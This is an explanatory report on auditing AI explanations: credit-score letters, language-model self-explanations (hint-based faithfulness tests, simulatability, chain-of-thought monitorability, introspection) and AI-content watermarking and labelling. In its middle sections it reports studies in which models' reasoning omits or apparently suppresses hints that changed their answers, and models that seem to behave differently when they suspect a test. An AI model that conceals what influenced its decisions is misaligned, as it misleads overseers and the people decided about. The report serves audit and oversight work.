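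Running a second explanation method takes little effort, but it is easy to read too much into the comparison. LIME describes the model's behaviour near one applicant, while SHAP divides the difference between the applicant's score and a reference score among the inputs, so the two can differ without either being wrong. Agreement is mildly reassuring, and auditors can use disagreement mainly to choose which cases to examine by changing the inputs directly.

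### Whether the applicant can use it

A letter that gives the true reason for a decision can still be useless or misleading to the applicant. To test for this, the auditor could show the letters to 40 people who resemble the bank's applicants and ask them what the bank held against the applicant, what would have changed the decision and which facts they would check for mistakes. The auditor would then compare their answers with how the model makes its decisions. If most of them think that paying off a credit card would have been enough to change the decision, and it wouldn't have been, the letter is misleading.

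An applicant can do little about some reasons for a decision, such as her age or how long she has lived at her address. The letter should still give these reasons, because she may want to contest them or correct the data behind them. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation, calls for explanations under Article 86 to enable people to challenge decisions effectively. If the bank had recorded the wrong moving date, the applicant would probably find out only if the letter gave her time at the address as a reason.

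### What an outsider cannot check

An explanation can fit the applicant's file, match the outcome and sound reasonable even if the system decided on other grounds. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares this to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour and blames their shoes. The person turned away can check their own shoes, but not whether the bouncer would have admitted someone else in the same shoes. Le Merrer and Trédan prove that nobody can detect such a lie from a single explanation by a remote system, which is all that an applicant with one letter has.

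Someone who can submit many applications has a better chance of catching a decision made on illegitimate grounds, by looking for two applications that match on every legitimate ground but get different answers. Le Merrer and Trédan measured how rare such pairs are, using 30 neural networks trained on a German dataset of 1,000 bank customers. Swapping sex and marital status between real profiles changed the decision in 0.27% of cases. Swapping those together with age, employment and foreign status changed it in 4.25%. They estimate that an outsider would need to test between 160 and 2,555 pairs for 99% confidence of finding one. Their figures correspond to 99.9% confidence, and 99% takes roughly 107 to 1,700 pairs. Even these lower numbers are more than a refused applicant could submit, and a company can block anyone who sends too many queries.

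An auditor who sees only a company's past decisions and explanations is worse off than one who can submit test cases. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) treats an explanation as a simple rule that should hold for a group of similar cases. To check the rule, the auditor needs to see other members of the group. The paper proves that, in the worst case, the data required grows roughly in inverse proportion to the group's share of the population. If an explanation covers one applicant in 10,000, it will apply to only two or three of the bank's 24,000 decisions.

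The groups can be far smaller than that. In an artificial example with d inputs, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg show that a simple linear rule either fails for at least a sixth of its group or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population. With 11 inputs, that limit is one case in 59,049. Loan data is a relatively favourable case because it has fewer inputs than an image, and some tools make their groups as large as possible. The proof also doesn't cover SHAP. But Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg regard even a successful check as necessary, not sufficient, for trusting the company, and they see no solution unless the auditor has more access to the model.

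In the experiments in *XAudit* (2022), explanations considerably reduced the average number of queries an auditor needed. However, the study left approximate or incorrect explanations to future work, and an auditor of the bank's letters can't assume that the explanations in them are correct.

### What internal access adds

Inside the bank, the auditor can run thousands of input variations through the archived model without query limits. Some of those runs should test inputs that no letter mentions. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) supports this with work on language models that report which factors influenced them. If the checks depend only on the reported factors, a model can benefit from omitting one. Reserving a small share of the checks for factors chosen independently of the report removes that incentive without increasing the total number of checks.

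Internal access also lets the auditor trace how the reason for a decision gets from the scoring model to the letter, which may be the quickest test. If the system's settings show that the letter-writing model receives no information about what lowered the score, any reason it gives is correct only by chance.

A private auditor has no legal right to any of this. The Court of Justice of the European Union requires companies to show protected information to authorities and courts, but not to a firm the bank has hired. The scoring model belongs to the software company, so the bank would have to secure the auditor's access in its purchase contract. Without that access, the auditor can still report that particular letters are false, but should not conclude that the rest are true.

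## Auditing a language model's explanations of itself

The bank's scoring model always gives the same score for the same data, so the auditor can change one input and see how the score changes. Suppose the bank replaces it with a language model that reads the whole application, decides whether to lend and writes the reasons. Those reasons are a self-explanation, and the auditor has no table of points to compare them with. The same application may also get a different answer on a second run.

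### What the auditor gets to read

Many current language models write out some reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Models trained to produce long chains of thought are called reasoning models. An auditor might get the reasoning itself, a summary of it, or an explanation requested after the answer. An explanation written afterwards cannot have influenced the answer, so at best it accurately reconstructs how the model reached it. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) collects the two kinds of text separately, and gets the later explanations by asking the model to justify its answer without changing it.

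The developers of the leading closed models do not release the raw reasoning. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking*, no setting returns it. Customers can get a summary written by a different model, but on newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2 they have to ask for it. Each response also includes an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which customers can send back in a later request but cannot read. In older documentation, Anthropic told customers who needed the full reasoning of Claude 4 models to contact its sales team, but this arrangement may no longer exist.

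OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra similarly describes the reasoning as hidden, even when a customer carries it over from one request to the next. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* describes summaries as the only form in which users see the reasoning. OpenAI's gpt-oss, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, does output its raw reasoning, but OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* advises developers not to show it to end users.

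A bank that builds on a closed model can log at most a summary of the model's reasoning. Anthropic states that its summaries preserve the key ideas, but the bank's auditor can't check this without the original. The auditor would need access from the model's developer to draw any conclusion about the raw reasoning.

### Planting a hint

The best-known test of faithfulness uses multiple-choice questions:

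1. Ask the model a question and record its answer, say B.
2. Ask again, adding a hint that points to another answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is D."
3. If the answer doesn't change to D, set the question aside, because the hint had no visible effect.
4. If it does change to D, read the reasoning. Reasoning that argues for D without mentioning the hint counts as unfaithful.

The score is the share of changed answers for which the reasoning acknowledges the hint. If the hint changes 20 of 100 answers and the reasoning acknowledges it in 5 of those 20, the score is 25%.

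The design goes back to Turpin and colleagues' *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to Young (2026), *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* showed that an answer suggested by a supposed expert, or a pattern in where the right answers appeared in worked examples, could sway models whose reasoning never mentioned it.

Chen and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added six types of hint to questions from MMLU and GPQA, two standard exams for AI models. The hints included a user's stated opinion, an answer in the question's metadata and information obtained unethically. By Young's account, when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Unfaithful reasoning was longer on average than faithful reasoning,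 so an auditor shouldn't treat length as a sign of faithfulness.

Young repeated the test with the same six types of hint on 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each type, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 of them. The models' scores ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its score better than its size did.

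How often the models' reasoning acknowledged a hint also depended on the type of hint. Across all the models, the rates were lowest for hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%) and to users' opinions (53.9%). Young also cites an experiment with 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Someone could therefore get a flattering score by choosing which hints to test. Where a hint appears and how it is delivered also affect the result, according to *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026).

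The score also depends on how the reasoning is marked. Three automated methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases produced overall scores up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints based on a user's opinion, agreement between two of the methods was as low as 0.06, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An audit report that gives a score is incomplete without a description of the marking method, because the method can decide whether the system passes.

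In Young's most useful result for auditors, a keyword search found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the final answers. Young interprets this gap as models recognising the hint's influence and then suppressing it. That may be too strong, since final answers can leave things out merely because they are short. Either way, a customer who sees only the answer would usually not learn about the hint.

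Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning without them. One sign was that a model gave the same answer to two questions that logically required opposite answers, with a different argument for each. Reasoning models were more faithful than other models, but not entirely.

### Predicting the next answer

Another approach is to ask whether an explanation is useful to its reader. If the bank's model gives unstable income as the reason for a refusal, a reader should be able to predict that the model would approve the same applicant with a permanent job.

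Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned this into a score. A predictor, in their case another language model, sees a question, the tested model's answer and a slightly altered question, and guesses how the tested model will answer the altered one. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

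normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose loan officers correctly predict the decisions of the bank's model on 160 of 200 altered applications (80%) without the explanations and on 172 (86%) with them. The score is the improvement divided by the largest possible improvement, which here is 0.06 ÷ 0.20, or 30%. A score of 0 means the explanations didn't help, and a negative score means they misled people.

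Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions about topics such as heart disease, income and staff turnover. The altered questions used real records that differed from the originals in at most two features, which avoided impossible cases. Every model's explanations helped, with gains of 11% to 36.5%. In absolute terms, accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points.

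The models' own explanations also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that a self-explanation contains some information that an outsider reading the same case wouldn't have.

However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors wrongly predicted the model's answer to the altered question after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car run into four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the sexes.

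In the income questions, changing the person's education made a highly misleading explanation about 1.4 times as likely, while changing race, sex or age made almost no difference. An auditor working for a lender who tests only protected characteristics could therefore miss many of the misleading explanations.

The test has practical weaknesses. Its result depends on which altered questions the auditor picks and how good the predictor is without help. A loan officer may also read an explanation differently than a language model does, so an auditor of the bank should probably use human participants as well as models, as *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* did. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) also compares predictions with and without the explanation to isolate the explanation's effect.

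An auditor who can query the model can also skip the predictor and test the stated cause directly. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built an automated system that does this. It looks for odd behaviour in a model's responses, proposes causes, edits the prompt and measures how often the behaviour recurs. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a line of code that produces random numbers, giving the range as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. The system proposed the names of the two parameters, "max" and "min", as the cause. The error occurred in 26 of 30 responses with those names, and in one after the system renamed them "a" and "b".

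A full investigation costs about $1 to $2, so an auditor could afford hundreds. Karvonen and colleagues rely only on the measured effect of each edit. They don't treat the resulting explanations as true, because many are probably partly wrong or miss an important cause.

### Catching a stated behaviour

OpenAI has moved away from faithfulness as a goal. Its researchers instead measure monitorability, which is whether a monitor, usually another model, can read a model's reasoning and predict a particular property of its behaviour. They do this in a December 2025 paper and a follow-up, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

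Monitorability fails if the relevant information is missing from the reasoning or if the monitor can't understand it. The reasoning doesn't have to be complete. For example, a model doing long multiplication may skip the step 2 × 2 = 4, which makes its reasoning less than fully faithful, but a monitor that can work out that step can still follow. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures legibility, meaning whether a person could read and follow the reasoning, and coverage, meaning whether it contains all the reasoning needed to produce the final output.

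For the bank, the property might be "this refusal depended on the applicant's nationality". OpenAI's score, called g-mean², in its simplest form multiplies the share of cases with the property that the monitor catches by the share of cases without it that the monitor clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72. One that flags every refusal scores zero, because it clears none of the cases without the property.

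The auditor also has to know which refusals really depended on nationality. OpenAI's intervention tests establish this by running each case many times with and without the suspected cause:

total effect = rate of the behaviour with the cause − rate without it

Suppose the model refuses an applicant in 3 of 30 runs when the nationality field is blank and in 9 of 30 when it is filled in. The total effect of filling in the field on the refusal rate is 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20. About three of the nine refusals would have happened anyway, so an auditor could not fairly expect the monitor to find nationality in the reasoning for all nine.

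Small differences like this often arise by chance. Even if a cause has no effect, about half of the measured effects will be above zero. Guan and colleagues now keep a case only if its effect is at least 1.96 times its standard error, a measure of how much such estimates vary by chance. The example just passes, because its standard error is about 0.10.

Selecting cases for their large effects creates another bias, because it favours cases whose effects look large by chance. Guan and colleagues therefore choose cases using 60% of the runs and calculate the score from the other 40%. They leave the result out if fewer than 10% of cases show a positive effect. This changed one of their findings. Monitorability had seemed to fall late in a training run, but the drop turned out to be noise from cases in which the model wasn't showing the behaviour.

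OpenAI plans to publish these scores for its future reasoning models. An auditor can use them as background, but nobody has established a pass mark. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by AI safety researchers, says it is unclear what level would be enough for safety in a given field. A good score also does not carry over to the next model. OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" for GPT-6 Astra compared with earlier models, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI concluded that auditors need techniques beyond reading the reasoning. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports weak evidence that its model may be harder to monitor too.

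### Introspection and internal activations

Self-explanations would deserve more trust if models could observe their own internal states. Lindsey (2026) tested whether they can at Anthropic, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Lindsey recorded a model's activations, the numbers it calculates while processing text, as it read a prompt in capital letters, then subtracted the activations for an ordinary prompt to get a pattern that represented "all caps". Lindsey added this pattern to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought.

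Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and linked it to loudness or shouting before it had written anything that could have revealed the answer. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time when the activation pattern was injected at the right strength and position, and false alarms were close to zero.

At those rates, a "yes" is much stronger evidence than a "no". In 100 trials with an injected thought and 100 without, the model would correctly report an injected thought in 20 trials and deny one in the other 180, and 80 of those denials would be wrong. An auditor who asks a model whether nationality affected its decision should therefore give little weight to a denial.

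The rates also vary a lot with the set-up. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters detected injected concepts 0.3% of the time by default. After the model read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the figure rose to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. Detection also varied by concept in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), where 242 of 500 concepts had detection rates of at least 32%.

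Noticing an injected concept is much simpler than explaining a refused loan. Lindsey warns that even when a model names the concept correctly, the rest of its description may be invented.

An auditor with access to the model's internals could read the activations instead of relying on what the model writes about itself, but so far this has helped less than hoped. Karvonen and colleagues gave a predictor a transcript and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked whether the edit would change the model's behaviour. They then added one of three tools that translate activations into words or labelled features. None of the tools improved predictions of naturally occurring behaviour, although all three had done well in earlier tests in which an auditor had to find a quirk that researchers had trained a model to hide. The tools usually detected both the suspected cause and the behaviour, but one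 tool's output described a causal link between them for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

Developers already publish results from readings of a model's internal states. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's finding that, in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, these readings suggested that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a choice. cheema criticises Anthropic for not estimating how much the behaviour changed or in which direction. An auditor can use such a reading as a reason to make test cases more realistic, but not as proof of why a model did something.

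### Too unreliable to certify, or useful for a narrow purpose?

One reading of this evidence is that nobody should certify self-explanations. The hint scores range from 25% to 90% across models, and also vary with the hint and the marking method. The true causes of a model's behaviour are usually unknown, so an explanation can't be compared with them directly. Guan and colleagues call faithfulness hard or impossible to measure in practice. Mythos 5's recorded reasoning led Anthropic to make a claim that it later withdrew, which shows that even experts with full access can be misled.

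Mayne and colleagues take the more favourable view. They argue that hint tests detect only failures, of a kind that will disappear as models get better at ignoring hints. The tests will then have little to measure, even if the explanations are no more faithful. Mayne and colleagues instead measure what an explanation gets right, and find that the best models' explanations correct roughly a third of a predictor's mistakes.

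Both views can be right, because explanations can be useful on average even if many of them are bad. A bank that uses self-explanations to find weaknesses in its system can tolerate one misleading explanation in 15, but an applicant it refuses gets only one letter and can't tell whether the explanation in it is misleading. The evidence therefore supports testing whether a model's explanations reveal a particular influence in a particular system, but not certifying that they are faithful in general.

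Training may eventually improve models' explanations of themselves. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether an edit to the prompt would change their behaviour, and the skill carried over to new kinds of prompts. Training them to explain their behaviour in their own words gave mixed results. They also cite a training method that raised scores by 35 percentage points on planted hints but by only 2 on more general questions, so a developer's improved hint score is weak evidence about a bank's letters.

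### A test that an auditor could sign

Suppose an employee still confirms each refusal and sees the model's explanation first. The bank claims: "If a colleague's note in the file turns an approval into a refusal, the explanation mentions the note." The claim matters because the employee might otherwise mistake the colleague's opinion for the system's independent judgement. The auditor could test it like this:

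1. Record the model version, instructions and settings, and agree that the test covers the explanation shown to staff. Set the pass mark in advance: an omission rate below 10%, at 95% confidence.
2. Draw 600 approved applications at random. Write notes that advise refusal, varying their wording, their supposed author and their place in the file, and keep them from the bank.
3. Run each application 30 times without a note and 30 times with one. Use 18 runs of each kind to choose cases, keeping an application only if the system approved it at least 17 times without the note and refused it at least 17 times with it.
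4. For each application kept, pick one refusal at random from the 12 unused runs with the note. Two people separately judge whether the explanation gives the note as a reason, and a third settles disagreements.
5. Repeat the marking on refusals whose files contain a harmless note, such as a record that the applicant phoned, after confirming that it doesn't affect the decision. Otherwise a system that blames every note it finds would pass.

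The strict rule for choosing cases means that almost none of the refusals would have happened without the note. If 120 applications qualify, the system can pass with up to six omissions. Suppose there are four, and no explanation blames a harmless note. The auditor could then sign this:

"In version 4.2 of the system, the explanation shown to staff mentioned a colleague's note in 116 of 120 tested cases where the note had turned an approval into a refusal. For notes and applications of the kinds tested, we are 95% confident that the explanation omits such a note in fewer than 7.5% of cases."

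The tests require 36,000 runs but little judgement apart from the marking, so the auditor might even be able to give reasonable assurance on this narrow claim. If the bank instead claimed that explanations help staff anticipate the system's decisions, the auditor would need to run the prediction test, with the bank's own employees making the predictions.

The report would have to state several limits. The test covers only notes with a decisive effect, and explanations may mention weaker influences less often. The 7.5% allows for sampling error but not for mistakes in marking or the possibility that the model treats planted notes differently from real ones. The result does not cover the hidden reasoning or any other reason in the explanation, and it no longer applies once the bank changes the model or its instructions. The auditor would have to test separately whether the explanations would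 reveal the influence of an applicant's nationality.

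## Auditing the marking and labelling of AI-generated content

An AI label is easier to audit than a model's explanation of its own decision. Nobody can be certain why a language model refused a loan, but an auditor who generates an image knows that AI made it and can follow it online to check whether viewers are told. If they aren't, it is harder to establish which company failed, because several handle the image and each is responsible for only part of the labelling.

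### One image from generator to viewer

Suppose the bank opens a branch in Lisbon and its marketing team wants a photograph of a queue outside. There was no queue, so an employee generates an image of one with AI, crops it and posts it on social media. The AI Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or manipulated image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. The picture probably qualifies because it shows a real building with a queue that never existed.

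The generator's provider has to mark the picture first. Under Article 50(2), the marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted, turns these requirements into more specific commitments. Images, audio, video and text in files such as PDFs generally need at least two layers of marking (digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark) because no single technique is good enough yet. Plain text, such as a chat reply, can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and text shorter than 200 tokens doesn't need one. A token is a word or part of a word, so a refusal letter of under 150 words might not need a watermark.

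The code is voluntary. The European Commission (2026) has assessed it as adequate, and its section for providers has 95 signatories, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Companies that don't sign must show by other means that they comply with Article 50, and may have to compare their measures with the code's, according to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026). An auditor can therefore use the code as a starting point for any provider, but a provider that hasn't signed the code and departs from it has not necessarily broken the law.

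Next, the employee crops the picture and uploads it, and the platform makes its own smaller copy. Under the code, the provider's marks should survive such ordinary handling, and the provider must prohibit users from deliberately removing metadata marks. The code only encourages platforms to preserve metadata. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) points out that it is unclear how the law would divide liability between the companies involved if someone removes the marks from a deepfake and spreads it.

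Under Article 50(4), the bank must make sure the picture carries a visible label when viewers first see it. The code calls for an icon built around the letters "AI" that viewers can see without clicking. The generator or the platform may offer a button that adds the icon, but the bank remains responsible if nobody uses it.

California's AI Transparency Act gives providers and platforms more of the work. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes an amendment that took effect on 30 September 2026. The law now covers anyone who produces a generative AI system publicly accessible in California, whereas before it covered only those with more than a million monthly users. Providers must embed a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio that gives the provider's name, the system and version, the time and a unique identifier,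 and they must offer a free tool for checking content. The amendment dropped the duty to offer users a visible label. From January 2027, under a 2025 amendment listed by CalMatters, large platforms will have to detect these disclosures, show them to users and leave them in place. State authorities can seek significant civil penalties, but private individuals can't sue, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026).

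| Step | EU, under Article 50 and the code | California |
|---|---|---|
| The generator adds a mark | Provider | Provider |
| The mark survives handling | Provider, as far as feasible; platforms only encouraged to help | Provider; large platforms too from 2027 |
| The platform reads the mark | No duty | Large platforms from 2027 |
| The viewer sees a label | Deployer, for deepfakes and some published text | Large platforms from 2027 |
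| The viewer can check the content | Provider, through a detection tool | Provider, through a verification tool |

China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, already place duties on platforms. Generators must put a label in the file's metadata and, in many cases, a visible one on the content. Platforms must check the metadata of uploaded files and add a notice of their own. If the metadata is missing but the platform finds other signs of AI, it must tell viewers that it suspects the content is AI-generated.

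### Signed metadata

Metadata is information stored in a file alongside the picture, such as the date and the camera. The main standard for signing it comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. The EU code doesn't name the standard, but IPTC (2026), a technical standards body for the news industry, considers it the only technology that meets the code's description.

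A generator that follows the standard works roughly like this:

1. It writes a set of statements about the picture, for example that AI generated it, with which tool and when.
2. It calculates a hash of the picture, the same kind of short fingerprint that protects log entries, and adds it to the statements.
3. It signs the whole set with a private key and attaches a certificate that identifies the signer.

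Anyone can then use software to recalculate the hash and check the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if someone has changed the picture or the statements since they were signed. False alarms are very rare because an ordinary photograph has almost no chance of carrying a valid signature from an AI company.

Because metadata is attached to the picture instead of being part of it, a copy can lose the metadata and then look like any other picture. A valid signature shows only who made the statements in the metadata, so a viewer still has to trust the signer to have told the truth.

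### Watermarks and the z-test

A watermark is embedded in the content itself. An image generator can make tiny changes across many pixels, too small for people to notice, in a pattern that a detector with the right key recognises. Because the pattern is spread across the picture, it can often survive handling that removes the metadata. But detection depends on how closely the pixels match the pattern, so a detector can miss a watermarked image or flag one that has no watermark.

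Text watermarks work on the choice of words. In a method that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland published in 2023, a secret key and the previous token divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list before the model picks each new token. The model then slightly favours green tokens. A reader sees ordinary prose, but a detector with the key can count the green tokens and calculate:

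z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of tokens, g is the number of green ones, and γ (gamma) is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. Text without the watermark should contain about γT green tokens. The denominator is the standard deviation, which is how far that count typically varies by chance.

If half the vocabulary is on the green list, a 200-token text without a watermark should have about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7. If the detector counts 130, the z-score is 30 ÷ 7.07, or about 4.2. A count that high would occur by chance in about one unwatermarked text in 75,000.

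Short texts give much weaker evidence. In a text of 50 tokens, 33 green tokens are a slightly higher share (66% instead of 65%), but z is only 2.3, and about one unmarked text in 60 would score as high. This is why the code sets a minimum length of 200 tokens. According to the code, this minimum is expected to fall as methods improve.

The one-in-75,000 figure also assumes that each token's colour is independent of the others. A bank's letters repeat stock phrases, and with the same key, a repeated pair of tokens always gets the same colour, so counts can vary more than the formula allows. An auditor should therefore measure false alarms on real letters written by people instead of relying on the formula. Standard wording also weakens the watermark because it leaves the model fewer choices.

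Anthropic has described how it watermarks text from Claude, and Google appears to have been doing something similar with Gemini, according to Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026). Commercial systems may differ from the green-list method, so the auditor needs to know which test a provider's detector runs.

### What an auditor would measure

The simplest measure is the share of outputs that carry a mark. The auditor generates images through every route the provider offers, such as the website, phone app, editing tool and developer interface, and saves them in each available format. An overall percentage could hide a complete failure on one route, for example if a provider marks everything from its website but nothing from its phone app. The auditor should count metadata and watermarks separately and calculate the sample size needed for each route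 as described earlier.

Detection is harder to express in one number. Most watermark detectors calculate a score and raise a flag above some threshold. A lower threshold catches more marked images but also flags more unmarked ones, so a provider's claim to "detect 99%" is almost meaningless without its false-alarm rate. To compare providers fairly, an auditor can fix that rate at, say, 1%:

- Run 10,000 unmarked images through the detector, including photographs, drawings and other companies' AI images.
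- Set the threshold so that the detector flags no more than 100 of them.
- Run 1,000 marked images and count the flags. If there are 950, the detection rate is 95% at a 1% false-alarm rate.

The auditor needs the detector's scores to adjust its threshold. If a public tool answers only yes or no, the auditor has to report both rates as they are.

The code requires signatories to test error rates on their own content and on other content, but it doesn't set a maximum error rate. Until recognised benchmarks exist, providers use internal ones. Providers "may" bring in independent experts, so a third-party audit is optional even for signatories.

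To measure whether the marks survive, the auditor saves one copy of each marked image at lower quality and another at half the size, and posts a third on a platform and downloads it again. The auditor then runs the detector on all the copies and on unmarked images handled the same way, since compression could also cause false alarms. Suppose that after posting and downloading 300 marked images, the auditor can read the metadata in 120, the watermark in 285 and at least one of the two in 288. Under the code, the layers are judged together, so the provider scores 96%. But a platform that checks only metadata could label at most 40% of the images. The audit report should give both figures, because the provider's score alone would suggest that the labels work.

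For visible labels, the auditor can begin by checking whether the icon is there, whether it appears at first sight, and whether it stays on screen long enough. AI Forensics, a nonprofit that investigates platforms, found that TikTok users' own disclosures were often buried in a long list of hashtags, so they would fail such a check despite being present.

An audit should also check whether people understand the label. The Commission tested its icon designs on people in several EU countries. All the designs were easy to notice, but those with a word such as "modified" were significantly clearer. An auditor should also test labels on people who aren't looking for them. For example, 200 people could scroll through a copy of a social media feed without knowing the purpose of the test, then answer questions about what they saw. If 120 noticed the label on the picture of the queue, and 90 of those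 understood that AI had made the picture, the label informed 45% of viewers.

The auditor should also ask about the unlabelled pictures in the feed. People who see labels on some AI images may assume that everything unlabelled is real, so a platform that labels a third of its AI content could make viewers more confident that the other two thirds is real. The auditor could test this by showing a second group the same feed without labels.

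A provider can truthfully advertise that it marks 98% of its images even if most viewers never learn that AI made them, because failures at each step add up. Suppose the provider marks 980 of 1,000 images, 880 still have a readable mark after posting, and the platform labels 600. If 45% of the people who see a labelled image learn from the label that AI made it, then on average only 27% of the people who see one of the 1,000 images learn this.

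### How often a flag is right

How far an auditor can trust a detector's flags depends partly on how much of the content is AI-generated. Suppose a detector catches 95% of AI-generated images and wrongly flags 1% of other images. If the auditor runs it on 100,000 images, of which 5% are AI-generated, it flags 4,750 of the 5,000 AI-generated images and 950 of the 95,000 others. About one in six of its flags is therefore wrong.

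| AI share of 100,000 images | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47,500 | 500 | 99% |
| 5% | 4,750 | 950 | 83% |
| 0.5% | 475 | 995 | 32% |

The detector is the same in every row. A newspaper that checks only pictures it already suspects might get results close to the top row, while a platform that scans every holiday photo could get results close to the bottom row, where two flags in three are wrong. An audit report that gives the detection and false-alarm rates should therefore also state the mix of content the provider intends the tool for.

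Using many detectors raises the chance of a false alarm. Hof (2026), in *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, imagines a hundred companies that all run the same open model and each mark its output with a different key. Checking a post would then mean trying a hundred detectors. If each had a 1% false-alarm rate and they erred independently, the chance that at least one would wrongly flag a human-made post would be 63%. With the stricter threshold in the text example, one false alarm in 75,000, that chance would be only about one in 750.

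The code requires signatories to make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027. They can agree on a common way to query each other's detectors, add a public "signpost" to content that indicates which detector to use, or build a shared detector. That should solve the problem of finding the right detector, but an auditor would still have to measure the combined system's false-alarm rate.

### Indicator's three audits

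The best evidence on how labels work in practice comes from journalists. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, has run three audits without needing a contract with any of the companies.

In October 2025, Indicator reported that it had published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos over three weeks on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators, and TikTok labelled videos from its in-app tool but no other AI videos.

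Meta, Pinterest and TikTok declined to comment on the record. Speaking on background, they did not dispute the findings and said labelling was a work in progress that would improve. Google, LinkedIn and OpenAI did not respond. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helps lead the C2PA effort, acknowledged that platforms display labels inconsistently and said many read the metadata but sometimes use it only internally.

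For the second audit, in March 2026, Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on the same five platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October.

IPTC (2026) explained many of the failures by comparing the metadata each generator writes with the metadata each platform reads. OpenAI and Google used different versions of C2PA metadata. Meta used an older, unsigned field that IPTC maintains.

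| Platform | OpenAI's content | Google's content | Meta's content |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | Labelled | Labelled | Not labelled |
| Pinterest | Labelled | Not labelled | Labelled |
| Instagram | Apparently not read | Apparently not read | Some labelled |

So LinkedIn and Pinterest got the same score for different reasons. IPTC recommends that generators write both kinds of metadata. It has an interest in promoting its own field, but the table supports the advice, since each of these platforms would probably have been able to read at least one of them.

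The third audit, in August 2026, examined detection tools instead of labels. Indicator and WITNESS, a human rights organisation, looked at 13 companies whose websites appeared to exceed California's threshold of a million monthly users at the time. The companies included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Adobe, Midjourney and the audio company ElevenLabs. The researchers left out Anthropic because it doesn't generate photorealistic images or videos. They found no dedicated public detector for seven of the 13. They ran 243 tests on the other six companies' tools, and only one tool recognised every image from its own company's generator.

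### What such samples can prove

Indicator's samples are strong evidence against broad promises. In 2024 a LinkedIn executive said that the company wanted to ensure that "everyone can accurately identify AI-generated images and video". A few dozen unlabelled posts are enough to show that LinkedIn hadn't achieved this. The researchers had made the pictures themselves, so they could not have misjudged which ones were AI-made.

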